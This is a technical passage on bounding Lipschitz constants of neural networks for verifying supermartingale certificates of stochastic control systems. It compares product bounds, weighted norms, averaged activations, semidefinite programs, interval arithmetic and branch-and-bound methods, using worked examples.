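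For example, suppose V has the minimum slope of 27.6 for p = 0.999999 and the system moves 0.05 per step in the direction that lowers V. Without noise, V falls by 1.38 per step. Triangular noise in the same direction reduces this decrease as follows.

| Largest disturbance | Cost of the noise | Decrease left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | 0.01 | 1.37 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| 0.2 | 2.10 | none |

With A = 6 and r = 1, the first row allows a mesh of about 0.008, almost the limit from the step-length condition, and the second allows about 0.005. In the third row, V rises by the logarithmic measure, and no mesh is fine enough.

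For small disturbances, the noise term is about half the variance of V at the next state, so it grows with the square of the slope. Doubling V doubles the decrease but roughly quadruples the noise term. The threshold penalty is therefore useful for logarithmic certificates. The threshold must be at least r times the lower limit in the table, and a value not far above that keeps the noise term small.

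### An order for the decisions

The policy comes first because it affects the mesh, which affects δ. In each step below, the first part follows from the mathematics and the second is a rule of thumb.

1. **L_π.** The policy should make the shortest step s large relative to A. In practice, the user can lower the ceiling on π until simulations show that the shortest average movement outside the target starts to shrink. The ceiling of 4 that Ansaripour and colleagues used on two small systems is a possible starting point.

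2. **τ.** The mesh must be below s/(rA). Half that value is a reasonable first choice, because V rarely falls at its steepest slope everywhere and the verifier's upper limit on the average uses up some of the decrease. For r, the user can train a first candidate and divide its product bound by the steepest slope found by sampling. This never underestimates r. If the grid is too large, the options are a gentler policy or a larger target that leaves out the slowest states.

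The program can also refine the mesh during a run. Lechner and colleagues multiply it by 0.2 after four failed rounds, which gives 25 times as many points in two dimensions. Ansaripour and colleagues halve it every second round starting with the fifth, but only if V decreases on average at every point that the verifier checks.

3. **δ.** With a fixed training decrease D, the ceiling has to lie between rD/s and D/(τA), and δ is the ceiling multiplied by τA. The middle of the range leaves room for error on both sides. For D = 0.1, r = 2, s = 0.05 and τA = 0.012, a ceiling of 6 gives δ = 0.072. For a reach-avoid certificate, the ceiling also has to be at least r times the lower limit set by p. If the network's product bound is normalised to 1, a ranking supermartingale needs no δ at all.

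4. **λ.** No choice of λ can make a false certificate pass. It determines when training respects the ceiling. Scaling V up until L_V rises by 1 adds λ to the penalty and lowers each violation by at most s/r. The penalty therefore prevails once the share of training points with a violation drops below λr/s. With r = 2 and s = 0.05, this share is 4% for λ = 0.001 and 20% for λ = 0.005. The published values of 0.0005 and 0.001 are sensible starting points for networks with one or two hidden layers. If L_V stays above the ceiling when few violations remain, λ is probably too low. If L_V stays at the ceiling while many points still fail, it is worth checking the range in step 3 before lowering λ.

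## How loose the product bound is

The looseness factor r is the product bound divided by the exact Lipschitz constant. It is only about 1.14 for the small worked network, but in published measurements of small trained networks with two inputs, it ranges from under 3 to possibly 1,100. The bound is far looser for deep image classifiers.

### Four causes

The product bound assumes that every layer stretches a change in its input by the largest possible factor at the same state. This assumption can fail for several reasons.

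The product bound can be loose because successive layers may stretch different directions most. In *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, Scaman and Virmaux (2018) show that the Euclidean bound is exact only if the activations map the direction that one layer stretches most onto the direction that the next layer stretches most. They also analyse an extreme case in which each wide layer has one dominant direction and these directions are random. Even the most favourable choice of active units then preserves only about 1/π of the stretch at each activation layer. A network with five weight matrices has four such layers, so its bound is at least about π⁴ ≈ 97 times too large. Most real matrices stretch several directions by similar amounts, which makes the bound less loose.

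In the 1-norm, the same mismatch explains the whole gap in the worked network. Its second input has weights of size 1 and 3 to the two hidden units, whose outgoing weights have sizes 1 and 2. The product bound treats both outgoing weights as if they had size 2, which gives (1 + 3) × 2 = 8. Multiplying each incoming weight by the outgoing weight of the same hidden unit gives the exact constant, 1 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 7.

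Effects with opposite signs can also cancel. If an input reaches the output along two active paths with weights 1 and −1, the effects add up to 0, but norms based on absolute values give 2. Pintore and Després measured this effect in 1,000 random networks with 8 inputs, hidden layers of 10 and 6 units, and 3 outputs. For each network, they tried every combination of active and inactive hidden units and recorded the steepest slope in the ∞-norm, which averaged 14% of the product bound. Multiplying the matrices of absolute values, which removes the mismatch between layers but still ignores signs, gave 55%. The mismatch accounts for a factor of roughly 1.8, and the signs for a further factor of roughly 3.8.

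Some combinations of active units never occur at any state, so even the 14% may be too high. This matters most for networks with few inputs. For example, the certificate network with 128 hidden units, random weights of +1 and −1, and no biases has a column-sum bound of 128. If each unit could be on or off independently, switching on only the units that push V in the same direction would give a slope of about 70. With two inputs, however, no state produces that combination. The steepest slope that occurs is about 13 on average, so r is about 10.

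Finally, the steepest slope may lie outside the states under study and their possible next states, which are the only places the proof needs a constant. For example, V(x) = |x| + 10 max(0, x − 2) has an exact constant of 11 over all x, but its slope never exceeds 1 for |x| ≤ 0.5. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (Khromov and Singh, 2023) goes further and considers only inputs that resemble the data. That is reasonable for an image classifier, but a certificate has to hold at every state under study, including those that simulations rarely visit.

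### A network that computes x

A ReLU network can pass its input through unchanged by computing

relu(x) − relu(−x) = x,

where relu(x) = max(0, x). Pintore and Després use this construction to carry positive and negative values through the layers of a larger network. Its exact constant is 1. The first weight matrix is a column with entries 1 and −1, and the second is a row with the same entries, so the product bound is 2 in the 1-norm, the Euclidean norm and the ∞-norm.

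Chaining k copies makes the gap grow exponentially in k. Where two copies join, the output row of the first and the input column of the second merge into a single matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which has norm 2 in all three norms. The column-sum norm is 2 for the first matrix, 2 for each of the k − 1 merged matrices, and 1 for the last, so the product is 2^k. Ten copies still compute x, but their bound is 1,024.

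The stretched directions line up perfectly in this network, so the gap exists because relu(x) and relu(−x) are never both positive. If they could be, the slope would be 2^k. Trying every combination of active units, including those that never occur, therefore also gives 2^k. A tighter method has to use the fact that the two units are never both active.

The looseness comes from the weights, since another network can compute the same function with a smaller bound. For example, relu(x + 1) − 1 also equals x when x ≥ −1, and its product bound stays at 1 however many copies are composed.

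Useful functions can have the same problem. Pintore and Després build networks that approximate x² between 0 and 1, where extra layers improve the approximation. The bounds below use row sums.

| Hidden layers | Exact constant | Product bound | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 9 | 5.1 |
| 3 | 1.875 | 33 | 17.6 |
| 6 | 1.98 | 2,049 | about 1,030 |

### Lower limits on the exact constant

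For most networks r is unknown because the exact constant is unknown. The constant lies between any lower limit on it and the product bound.

The simplest lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is the largest gradient size that a search finds. Luo and colleagues explain that the exact constant on a convex set of states equals the largest gradient size there, so a thorough enough search can come arbitrarily close. The right measure of gradient size depends on the norm used for distances. With 1-norm distances and one output, it is the largest absolute entry of the gradient. For a policy with several outputs, it is the largest column sum of absolute values in the Jacobian.

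A ReLU network's slope is constant within each linear piece, so gradient-based optimisation cannot find the steepest piece, as Scaman and Virmaux point out. On a ten-layer network with two inputs, their grid search found a slope of 17.1. Simulated annealing, a form of random search, found only 5.77, less than the 10.04 at the steepest data point. A poor search can thus make r look three times as large as it is. The gradient does not exist where a ReLU unit switches on or off, but software still returns a number there, which may exceed the exact constant. Random sampling almost always avoids these points, but a regular grid may hit them.

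The norm of the product of the weight matrices is easy to compute. For a ReLU network, it is another lower limit on the exact constant if some state turns on every hidden unit, because the gradient there equals the product. In the worked network, both units are on at the state (1, 1). The product is (0, −7), and its 1-norm operator norm of 7 equals the exact constant. With nonnegative weights, large positive inputs turn on every unit that affects the gradient, so the norm is the exact constant over the whole space. For tanh, whose slope is 1 only at 0, the argument requires a state where every hidden unit receives an input of 0.

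Without such a state, the norm of the multiplied matrices can exceed the exact Lipschitz constant. For relu(x) − relu(−x), the norm is 2 and the exact constant is 1. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, call this norm a lower bound without stating a condition, and cite a paper by Combettes and Pesquet among others. The norm is always a lower bound on Combettes and Pesquet's upper bound, because that upper bound is an average of several terms, each at least as large as the norm. But their upper bound may itself exceed the exact constant.

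In the same paper, Fazlyab and colleagues trained networks with five hidden layers to recognise handwritten digits with over 97% accuracy. Their own, tighter upper bound came close to the norm of the multiplied matrices, and they concluded that the exact Lipschitz constants were also close to that norm. This follows only if the norm is a lower bound for these networks, which depends on the condition above.

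### What NP-hardness rules out

Scaman and Virmaux prove that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can compute it for every such network in time polynomial in the network's size.

The proof starts from a known hard problem, maximising a convex quadratic function over a high-dimensional cube. The maximum lies at a corner. Each hidden unit represents one coordinate of the corner, with 1 for on and 0 for off, so finding the network's steepest slope solves the original problem. The construction requires every combination of on and off to occur at some input, so the network needs at least as many inputs as hidden units.

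Certificates for small control systems have far fewer inputs than hidden units. With two state variables, each unit in the first hidden layer switches along a straight line in the plane. With 128 units, these lines divide the plane into at most 1 + 128 + 8,128 = 8,257 pieces, and V is linear on each piece. A program can find the exact constant, apart from rounding, by visiting every piece and recording the largest gradient entry. This takes fewer evaluations than one pass over the linear system's 105,000 grid points.

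The number of pieces grows quickly with the number of inputs and layers:

- With four state variables and one hidden layer of 128 units, there are at most about 11 million pieces.
- With two state variables and two hidden layers of 128 units, the size of the policy network, there are at most about 68 million.

NP-hardness therefore does not prevent exact computation for the certificates in the published experiments, but the cost rises steeply for larger ones.

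The result also depends on the norm. In the 1-norm, the networks from the proof are easy to handle because the program can process each input separately. It adds up the positive contributions of all hidden units to that input's slope, then the negative ones, and takes the larger total. The Euclidean norm is harder because the best combination of units has to make several slopes large at once.

### Measured gaps

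The table shows results for trained networks in the Euclidean norm. Its first six rows come from Scaman and Virmaux and the last from Khromov and Singh. A search gives only a lower limit on the exact constant, so each ratio is an upper limit on r.

| Network | Product bound | Steepest slope found | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, 4 layers of 20 units | 33.0 | 6.56 | 5.0 |
| Two inputs, 5 layers | 134 | 7.1 | 19 |
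| Two inputs, 7 layers | 295 | 6.51 | 45 |
| Two inputs, 10 layers | 19,248 | 17.1 | 1,126 |
| Convolutional digit classifier, 4 layers | 174 | 25.5 | 6.8 |
| Convolutional digit classifier, 10 layers | 4.5 million | 107.8 | about 42,000 |
| Two-input classifier with three classes | 389 | 144 | 2.7 |

Depth has the clearest effect on how loose the product bound is. Between 4 and 10 layers, the steepest slope of the two-input networks rose by a factor of 2.6, while the product bound rose by a factor of nearly 600. The ratios for the digit classifiers are less reliable, because their slopes come from simulated annealing, which performed poorly on the smaller networks.

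For the two-input classifier, Khromov and Singh computed the gradient at a million points across the whole input region. The steepest slope they found was only 6% above 135.8, the steepest at the training points. The two values are close because the function changes most near the boundaries between classes, and the training points lie close to those boundaries. A certificate has no class boundaries, so there is no similar reason to expect its steepest slope near the sampled states.

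For ResNet50, a 50-layer image classifier, the product bound exceeded the steepest slope found using 200,000 images by about 40 orders of magnitude. Before training, the bound was already about 10²⁷. Searching harder for steep slopes is unlikely to close much of the gap between the bound and the steepest slope found. In a test on a related classifier, creating new inputs by mixing the 1,000 images where the slope was steepest raised the slopes by less than a factor of 2.

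Random and trained networks are harder to compare. In the random-weight networks that Pintore and Després tested, the product bound was 3.6 to 17 times the steepest slope over all combinations of active units. These ratios are lower limits on r, whereas those in the table are upper limits, and the norms also differ.

Khromov and Singh followed the same networks through training. They write that the upper limit (the product bound) and the lower limit (the steepest slope at the training points) start at similar values and then drift apart, which describes the absolute distance between them, not their ratio. In a network with 256 units per hidden layer, the bound grew by a factor of 66 and the slope by a factor of 63, so their ratio rose by only about 5%. With 65,536 units, the factors were 10 and 40, so the ratio fell to a quarter of its initial value. Ordinary training made both networks much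 steeper without making the bound much looser relative to the slope.

None of these networks is a certificate. A certificate with one hidden layer avoids the exponential growth with depth, so a single-digit r is plausible after training. It is not guaranteed, because the random network with one hidden layer has r ≈ 10. The policy π has two hidden layers, so its bound is probably looser than V's.

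### Whether the penalty narrows the gap

The threshold penalty acts on the product bound, so it favours weights that give a small bound for the same function. Such weights exist in many cases, because the rescaling that leaves a ReLU network's output unchanged also works for a single hidden unit. In the worked network, doubling the second unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weight gives

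h₂ = max(0, 2x₁ + 6x₂)

V(x) = h₁ − h₂

The column sums of the first matrix are now 4 and 7, and every outgoing weight has size 1. The product bound drops from 8 to 7 and r drops to 1, although V is the same function. In any ReLU network with one hidden layer and one output, making all outgoing weights equal in size this way removes the 1-norm mismatch between the two layers.

Balancing the weights does not remove looseness caused by cancelling signs or by units that are never active together. The network relu(x) − relu(−x) is already balanced and still has a bound of 2. Tightening the bound would require a different arrangement of units, such as relu(x + 1) − 1, which gradient descent may not find.

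The experimental evidence is indirect. Pintore and Després trained three convolutional digit classifiers with different strengths of weight decay, which penalises the sum of the squared weights, and compared the product bound with a tighter upper bound. The table gives the ratio of the two bounds in the 1-norm, using their less pessimistic treatment of max-pooling layers.

| Model | No weight decay | Strength 0.001 | Strength 0.01 |
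|---|---|---|---|
| A, with one max-pooling layer | 9.2 | 8.1 | 5.7 |
| B, with two max-pooling layers | 9.0 | 7.4 | 4.2 |
| C, as B but with twice as many filters and units | 11.1 | 10.5 | 6.3 |

The strongest weight decay reduced the product bound by a factor of 14 to 21, but it reduced the ratio by only about 40 to 50% because the other bound in the ratio also shrank. Test accuracy fell from 97–98% to 95–97%.

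These figures do not show how r changed, because the exact constant lies somewhere below the tighter bound. Weight decay also differs from the threshold penalty because it acts on every weight and has no threshold. The results make it plausible that penalising the product bound lowers r, but a direct test would train the same certificate with and without the penalty and compute the exact constant each time. Such a test is practical for networks with two inputs and one hidden layer, where the exact constant can be computed by counting the linear pieces.

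### The cost in grid points

If the Lipschitz bound on V is r times too large, the mesh must be r times finer for the same required margin, so a uniform grid in d dimensions needs r^d times as many points.

| r | 2 state variables | 3 state variables | 4 state variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.14 | 1.3 times | 1.5 times | 1.7 times |
| 2.5 | 6.25 times | 16 times | 39 times |
| 5 | 25 times | 125 times | 625 times |
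| 10 | 100 times | 1,000 times | 10,000 times |

In the linear-system example with L_V = 5 and K = 30, an r of 2.5 would mean that the exact constant of V is 2. Using that constant would lower K to 12 and allow a mesh of 0.005 instead of 0.002, which would reduce the grid from 105,000 points to 16,800.

A loose bound on the policy increases K further. Suppose the bound for π is 4 but its exact Lipschitz constant is 1.6, again a factor of 2.5. Using the exact constant would reduce the factor L_f(L_π + 1) + 1 from 6 to 3.6, so the loose bound makes K too large by another factor of 1.67. The effect is smaller than for V because part of K does not depend on the policy. Together, the two loose bounds make K about 4.2 times too large, which requires about 17 times as many points in two dimensions and 300 times as many in four.

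With local refinement, a tighter bound does not help on a cell that already passes on the coarsest mesh with the loose bound. The full factor of r^d therefore applies only in regions where the verifier has to refine the grid anyway.

### Diagnosing a failed check

A loose bound cannot make a false certificate pass, because raising L_V only raises the decrease that the verifier requires. Every certificate that passes with the product bound would also pass with the exact constant on the same grid. A false certificate could pass if the verifier used a lower limit instead. With the steepest slope at the training points, as in the two-input classifier, its constant would be at least 6% too small.

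Lower limits are still useful for diagnosing a failed check. Consider the candidate with L_V = 5, a smallest decrease of 0.05 and a required margin of 0.06. To pass on this grid, it would need a bound on V below 0.05/0.012 ≈ 4.17. A search for steep slopes over the states under study can then give two results:

- If it finds a slope of 4.5, no valid bound on V is low enough. The user has to refine the mesh, retrain V or improve the other constants in K.
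- If the steepest slope it finds is 3, a tighter bound might be enough for the same network to pass, so computing one is worth trying before any retraining.

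## Replacing the product bound with a tighter one

The proof that extends the check from grid points to all states works with any valid upper bound on the Lipschitz constants of V and π. The verifier can therefore replace the product bound with a tighter one without retraining the network.

### Weighting each hidden unit by its effect

Badings and colleagues tighten the bound by measuring changes in the hidden layers with weighted 1-norms. Their example has two inputs, two hidden ReLU units and one output:

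h₁ = max(0, 4x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, −x₁ + x₂)

V(x) = h₁ + 2h₂

The first weight matrix W₁ has the rows (4, −1) and (−1, 1), and W₂ is the row (1, 2). The largest absolute column sum of W₁ is 5 and the largest entry of W₂ is 2, so the product bound is 10.

This bound treats both hidden units as if their outgoing weight were 2, but h₁ has an outgoing weight of only 1. A weighted norm corrects this by multiplying the change in h₁ by 1/2 and the change in h₂ by 1. Raising x₁ by 1 then changes the hidden layer by at most 1/2 × 4 + 1 × 1 = 3, instead of 5. V changes by at most twice the weighted change, so the new bound is 3 × 2 = 6.

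The best importances come from a single backward pass through the network:

1. Give every output the importance 1.
2. For each unit in the layer before, multiply the absolute value of each outgoing weight by the importance of the unit it leads to, and add up the results.
3. Record the largest total as the layer's factor. Divide every total in the layer by this factor to get the units' importances.
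4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 back to the inputs, then multiply the factors.

In the example, the hidden units have totals of 1 and 2, so the factor is 2 and the importances are 1/2 and 1. The inputs have totals of 3 and 1.5, so the factor is 3 and their importances are 1 and 1/2. The bound is again 2 × 3 = 6. Multiplying it by each input's importance also shows that V changes by at most 6 per unit of x₁ and 3 per unit of x₂.

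Badings and colleagues prove that no other importances give a smaller product of norms. The divisions in step 3 cancel when the factors are multiplied, so the pass amounts to multiplying the matrices of absolute values and taking the largest column sum of the result. Pintore and Després write the bound directly in this form and also give a version for the ∞-norm.

The pass uses each weight once, so it takes little more computation than the product bound. Rescaling a ReLU network's weights between layers doesn't change the result, so the pass gives the exact constant of 7 for the small network from earlier without balancing its weights first.

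The method requires an activation that acts on each unit separately, because one that sorts pairs of values can move a change from a unit of low importance to one of high importance, which increases the weighted distance.

### Splitting ReLU into two halves

The weighted bound still ignores signs, so it misses effects that cancel. Averaged activations recover part of this loss. They use the identity

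relu(x) = ½x + ½|x|.

The first half is linear, so the two weight matrices around it merge into W₂W₁, where opposite signs can cancel. The second half has a slope of −1 or 1 and still needs the product of the norms. For one hidden layer this gives

L ≤ ½ (‖W₂W₁‖ + ‖W₂‖ × ‖W₁‖).

Badings and colleagues take this idea from Combettes and Pesquet and extend it to weighted norms. In their example, W₂W₁ = (2, 1), which has norm 2, and the results are as follows.

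| Norm for the hidden layer | Product of norms | With averaged activations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 1-norm | 10 | ½(2 + 10) = 6 |
| Weighted 1-norm | 6 | ½(2 + 6) = 4 |

The gradients show that 4 is the exact constant:

- With both units on, the gradient is (2, 1).
- With only h₁ on, it is (4, −1).
- With only h₂ on, it is (−2, 2).
- With both off, it is (0, 0).

The largest absolute entry is 4, and it occurs at the state (1, 0), for example.

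Either refinement can be more useful than the other. For |x| written as relu(x) + relu(−x), averaging lowers the bound from 2 to the exact value of 1, while weighting has no effect. Neither improves the bound of 2 for relu(x) − relu(−x), whose exact constant is also 1. The merged matrix for this function is 1 × 1 + (−1) × (−1) = 2, where both terms are positive and don't cancel.

Averaging works for any activation with a slope between 0 and 1, including tanh, sigmoid and softplus. It does not work in this form for GELU, whose slope goes outside that range.

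An implementation should reset the input importances to 1 before averaging. Suppose W₁ has the rows (3, 5) and (3, −5), and W₂ is (1, 1). The product bound is 10, and the backward pass gives the inputs importances of 0.6 and 1. The merged matrix is (6, 0), and its norm with these importances is 6/0.6 = 10, so the average is ½(10 + 10) = 10, which is no tighter than the product bound. With both input importances set to 1, the average is ½(6 + 10) = 8.

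The bound is tighter still if we average separately for each input and take the maximum at the end. This gives ½(6 + 6) = 6 for x₁ and ½(0 + 10) = 5 for x₂, so the bound is 6, which is exact. For a network with one hidden layer and one output, this version always equals the steepest slope over all combinations of active units. Any remaining looseness comes from combinations that no input produces. For the earlier certificate with random weights of +1 and −1, the bound falls from 128 to about 70.

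### More hidden layers

With several hidden layers, every ReLU layer splits into two halves, so the number of terms doubles with each layer. For two hidden layers, Pintore and Després use

L ≤ ¼ (‖W₃W₂W₁‖ + ‖|W₃| |W₂W₁|‖ + ‖|W₃W₂| |W₁|‖ + ‖|W₃| |W₂| |W₁|‖),

where |W| is the matrix of absolute values. They prove that this type of bound is never larger than the one from either refinement alone. It is also never larger than the bound of Badings and colleagues, who reuse one set of importances for every term.

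The sum has 8 terms for three hidden layers and 1,024 for ten. The terms share most of their factors, so a program can avoid listing them all by working backwards and computing one row of totals per layer. To get a layer's row, it multiplies each later layer's row by the absolute values of the merged matrix between the two layers, then adds the results. For ten hidden layers, this takes 66 merged matrices. The largest entry of the final row, divided by 2¹⁰, is a valid bound. It is never larger than the original sum because the maximum is taken after the terms are added.

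Badings and colleagues use three hidden layers of 128 units for both V and π. Their method takes 0.2 seconds to compute a bound, or 0.0002 seconds once the code is compiled.

### Following the weights through the dynamics

The same reasoning can tighten K itself. The usual formula reduces V to a single constant before combining it with the dynamics, which discards how sensitive V is to each variable. If V in the linear system changes by at most 5 per unit of x₁ and 1 per unit of x₂, the effects on V at the next state are smaller than the formula implies.

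| Change of 1 in | Largest change in the next V | With the single constant L_V = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 × 5 = 5 | 5 |
| x₂ | 0.045 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.125 | 5 |
| Action u | 0.45 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.75 | 4.75 |

With L_π = 4, a change of 1 in either state variable changes the action by at most 4, which adds 4 × 2.75 = 11. Adding the change in V at the present state gives 5 + 11 + 5 = 21 for x₁ and 1.125 + 11 + 1 = 13.125 for x₂. K is the larger of the two, 21, compared with 29 when the state and the action have separate constants. In two dimensions, the smaller K requires about 48% fewer grid points.

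### Semidefinite bounds

LipSDP, the method of Fazlyab and colleagues, finds a bound by solving an optimisation problem over the whole network. It gives a constant in the Euclidean norm. Take two states that differ by Δx. For hidden unit i, let aᵢ be the difference in its input before the activation and bᵢ the difference in its output. The slope of ReLU between any two points is between 0 and 1, so

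bᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ) ≥ 0.

For a network with one hidden layer and one output, the program looks for the smallest L and multipliers tᵢ ≥ 0 such that, for every Δx and every b,

L²‖Δx‖² − (W₂b)² − 2 × (sum of tᵢbᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ)) ≥ 0.

For differences that the network can produce, the sum is never negative, so the inequality implies that the output changes by at most L‖Δx‖. The left side is quadratic in Δx and b and linear in L² and the multipliers. Finding the smallest L² is therefore a semidefinite program, which standard solvers handle reliably.

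In the example of Badings and colleagues, the multipliers t₁ = 1 and t₂ = 6.8 give L² = 17. The resulting L, about 4.12, is the exact Euclidean constant, while the product of the largest singular values is about 9.62. For relu(x) − relu(−x), the method still gives 2 because its constraints apply to each unit separately and allow both to be on at once.

A Euclidean bound on V is valid for a 1-norm mesh, but using the Euclidean norm throughout can reduce the required margin. In two dimensions, the corner of a square cell is τ from the centre in the 1-norm but only about 0.71τ in the Euclidean norm. Suppose the Euclidean bounds for the linear system are again 5 for V and 4 for π. The dynamics have a Euclidean Lipschitz constant of about 1.19, and the state and action together change by at most √(1 + 4²) ≈ 4.12 times as much as the state alone. The required margin at a mesh of 0.002 is then about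 0.042 instead of 0.06.

Fazlyab and colleagues also proposed a tighter version with constraints on pairs of units, but those constraints are not always true. They require

(bᵢ − bⱼ)((aᵢ − aⱼ) − (bᵢ − bⱼ)) ≥ 0.

If one ReLU unit's input rises from 0 to 1 and another's rises from −2 to 0, then a = (1, 2) and b = (1, 0). The left side is 1 × (−1 − 1) = −2. A verifier should therefore use only the version with one multiplier per unit. It should also check the solver's answer, since a small numerical error can leave L slightly too low.

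The main drawback is the computation required. The program's matrix has one row for each input and hidden unit, so a certificate with two inputs and 128 hidden units needs 130 rows. The running time of standard solvers grows at least as the cube of the number of rows. Badings and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Wang, Hu and colleagues on making such programs scale, but they consider methods for global constants generally too computationally demanding for a loop that needs new constants several times per round.

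The matrix connects only neighbouring layers, so a program can process one layer at a time and choose its multipliers before moving on. If the work grows with the cube of the number of units, ten layers of 128 units take about a hundredth as much work this way as one problem with all 1,280 units. Choosing the multipliers early can loosen the bound, but it remains valid as long as the whole inequality holds.

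Scaman and Virmaux proposed another Euclidean bound, found by searching for the worst combination of active units separately at each hidden layer. For a layer of 128 units, an exact search would have to check 2¹²⁸ combinations. Pintore and Després note that Scaman and Virmaux therefore approximate this bound, but an approximation that may fall below the true maximum cannot be used in a proof.

### Interval bounds inside each cell

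One term of K covers the possibility that V is already lower elsewhere in the cell than at its centre. Badings and colleagues replace this term with a lower limit on V over the cell, which they compute with interval arithmetic. The check becomes

average next value of V < lower limit of V over the cell − τ × L_V × L_f(L_π + 1).

In the earlier calculation with K = 30, the Lipschitz part falls to 25, and the cell's variation in V replaces the other 5. For the pendulum, K is 215 and the replaced part is again only 5, so the change can save at most about 2%. Interval arithmetic also handles the initial and unsafe sets of a reach-avoid certificate without a Lipschitz constant, because there the verifier only has to compare the range of V with a fixed level.

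Interval bounds are usually tighter than Lipschitz bounds, but not always. For the same example network, the table shows how far V could fall below its value at the centre of a cell. Each cell extends 0.01 from its centre in each direction, so τ = 0.02.

| Centre of the cell | Interval arithmetic | Exact constant 4 × 0.02 | True fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| (1, 2) | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

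Both hidden units are on at (1, 2) and their effects partly cancel, but interval arithmetic treats them as independent. Both methods give valid limits, so the verifier can compute both and use the tighter one in each cell.

### Constants for one region

A network's slope within one region is often much smaller than its global Lipschitz constant. To bound the largest slope within a cell, a verifier can first use interval arithmetic to find which hidden units stay on or stay off throughout the cell. It then treats those units as fixed and applies the averaging formula only to the rest.

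In the example network, the exact constant is 4 near (1, 0), 2 near (1, 2) and (−1, 1), and 0 near (−1, −2). The method also solves the problem with relu(x) − relu(−x). If we split the line at 0, only one unit is on in each half and the constant there is 1, which proves that the global constant is 1.

A local bound may help even more with the policy. In the earlier system x' = x + u, the policy −5x with actions clipped to ±0.05 has a global constant of 5, so the mesh must be below 0.0071. But the clipped action is constant outside the target, so the policy's local constant is 0 there. The factor L_f(L_π + 1) + 1 falls from 7 to 2 and the limit on the mesh rises to 0.025, which makes the steep policy no harder to verify than a gentle one.

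Each constant has to hold over the region where it is used. For π this is the state cell, but V also needs a constant at the next states. For each noise cell, the verifier can compute a box that contains all next states from the state cell, and use a separate constant for each box. This takes more computation per state cell, so it makes sense to try the global constant first and compute local ones only where it fails.

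### Refining only where the check fails

Local refinement reduces the number of grid points without changing the network or its constants. Badings and colleagues call a failed check a hard violation if V does not decrease on average even at the centre of the cell, and a soft one otherwise. The verifier splits a cell only if its violation is soft.

For a soft violation, let D be the decrease at the centre and D′ the decrease measured from the lower limit of V over the cell. The suggested mesh is the larger of 0.8D/K and D′/K, where K no longer includes the term that the lower limit replaces. A mesh of D′/K would be enough for the old centre, but it is often smaller than necessary because the lower limit rises as the cell shrinks.

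Suppose V is 1 at the centre of a cell, its lower bound over the cell is 0.98 and its average next value is 0.91. With K = 25 and a mesh of 0.004, the check fails because it requires a next value below 0.98 − 0.1 = 0.88. The suggested mesh is the larger of 0.8 × 0.09/25 ≈ 0.0029 and 0.07/25 = 0.0028. Halving the cell in each direction gives 4 new cells with a mesh of 0.002. Splitting to a tenth of the mesh, as Lechner and colleagues do, would give 100 cells.

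The verifier does not have to recheck passing cells when it splits others. If it finds any hard violation, it stops refining and returns all violations to the learner, since the network has to change anyway. However, the verifier computes only an upper bound on the average next value, so an apparent hard violation can also come from noise cells that are too coarse.

### Verification without a global constant

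Branch and bound can check the whole decrease condition without a Lipschitz constant. For each cell, the verifier computes an upper bound on the average next value of V and a lower bound on its current value. The cell passes if the upper bound is below the lower bound by some positive amount. Otherwise, the verifier splits the cell and repeats the check on each part.

Interval arithmetic does not always allow larger cells. In the robot example with V(x) = x, consider a cell that extends τ from its centre c. Within it, V is at least c − τ now and on average at most c + τ − 0.005 at the next step. The cell passes if 2τ < 0.005, which is the same limit on the mesh as in the Lipschitz proof. Interval arithmetic treats the two values as independent, so it does not account for the fact that they rise together. Badings and colleagues did not test intervals alone for the decrease condition. They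 say that doing so would require piecewise linear upper and lower limits on the dynamics.

Intervals are better suited to systems in continuous time. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina, 2025) uses them to verify certificates for systems described by stochastic differential equations. The decrease condition there depends on the first and second derivatives of V at one state, so V does not need to be bounded at a separate next state.

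For example, suppose the state drifts towards 0 at a rate equal to x, with random disturbances of strength 0.1x. For V(x) = x², the expected rate of change is −x × 2x + ½(0.1x)² × 2. On the cell from 0.5 to 0.6, interval arithmetic gives at most −0.5 for the first term and 0.0036 for the second, so the expected value of V decreases at a rate of at least 0.496 throughout the cell. The certificate must be twice continuously differentiable, which generally rules out ReLU networks but allows smooth activations such as tanh.

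SMT solvers (satisfiability modulo theories) go further and can prove an algebraic statement for all states at once. Each ReLU becomes a choice between two cases, and the solver searches for a combination of cases and a state that violates the condition. For the robot, the noise has only two outcomes, so the average is a finite sum:

¾(x − 0.01) + ¼(x + 0.01) = x − 0.005.

A solver can confirm this decrease directly, while the Lipschitz method needs more than 1,800 grid points. With continuous noise, the average generally has no such simple formula. Badings and colleagues also point out that SMT does not scale to large networks, while grids and branch-and-bound scale poorly with the number of state variables.

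### Choosing a method for training and verification

Every global method in the table gives a valid upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. The middle columns show how tight each bound is on two small networks.

| Method | Example network (exact: 4) | relu(x) − relu(−x) (exact: 1) | Cost | Practical in the training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product bound | 10 | 2 | One pass over the weights | Yes |
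| Weighted norms | 6 | 2 | One pass over the weights | Yes |
| Weighted norms and averaging | 4 | 2 | Extra matrix products for deeper networks | Yes |
| Semidefinite bound | 4.12 | 2 | At least cubic in the number of hidden units | Rarely |
| Branch and bound, run to the end | 4 | 1 | Exponential in the worst case | No |

Badings and colleagues compared their method with LipBaB, a branch-and-bound program that returns a valid bound early and keeps improving it. Its first bound took 0.5 seconds and was on average 40% larger than theirs. LipBaB usually needed more than 100 seconds to find a better one, while a typical round of their verifier took about 20 seconds. Running LipBaB in every round would therefore take more time than it could save within that round. It could still be worthwhile for a final candidate that narrowly fails, because a pass would avoid further training.

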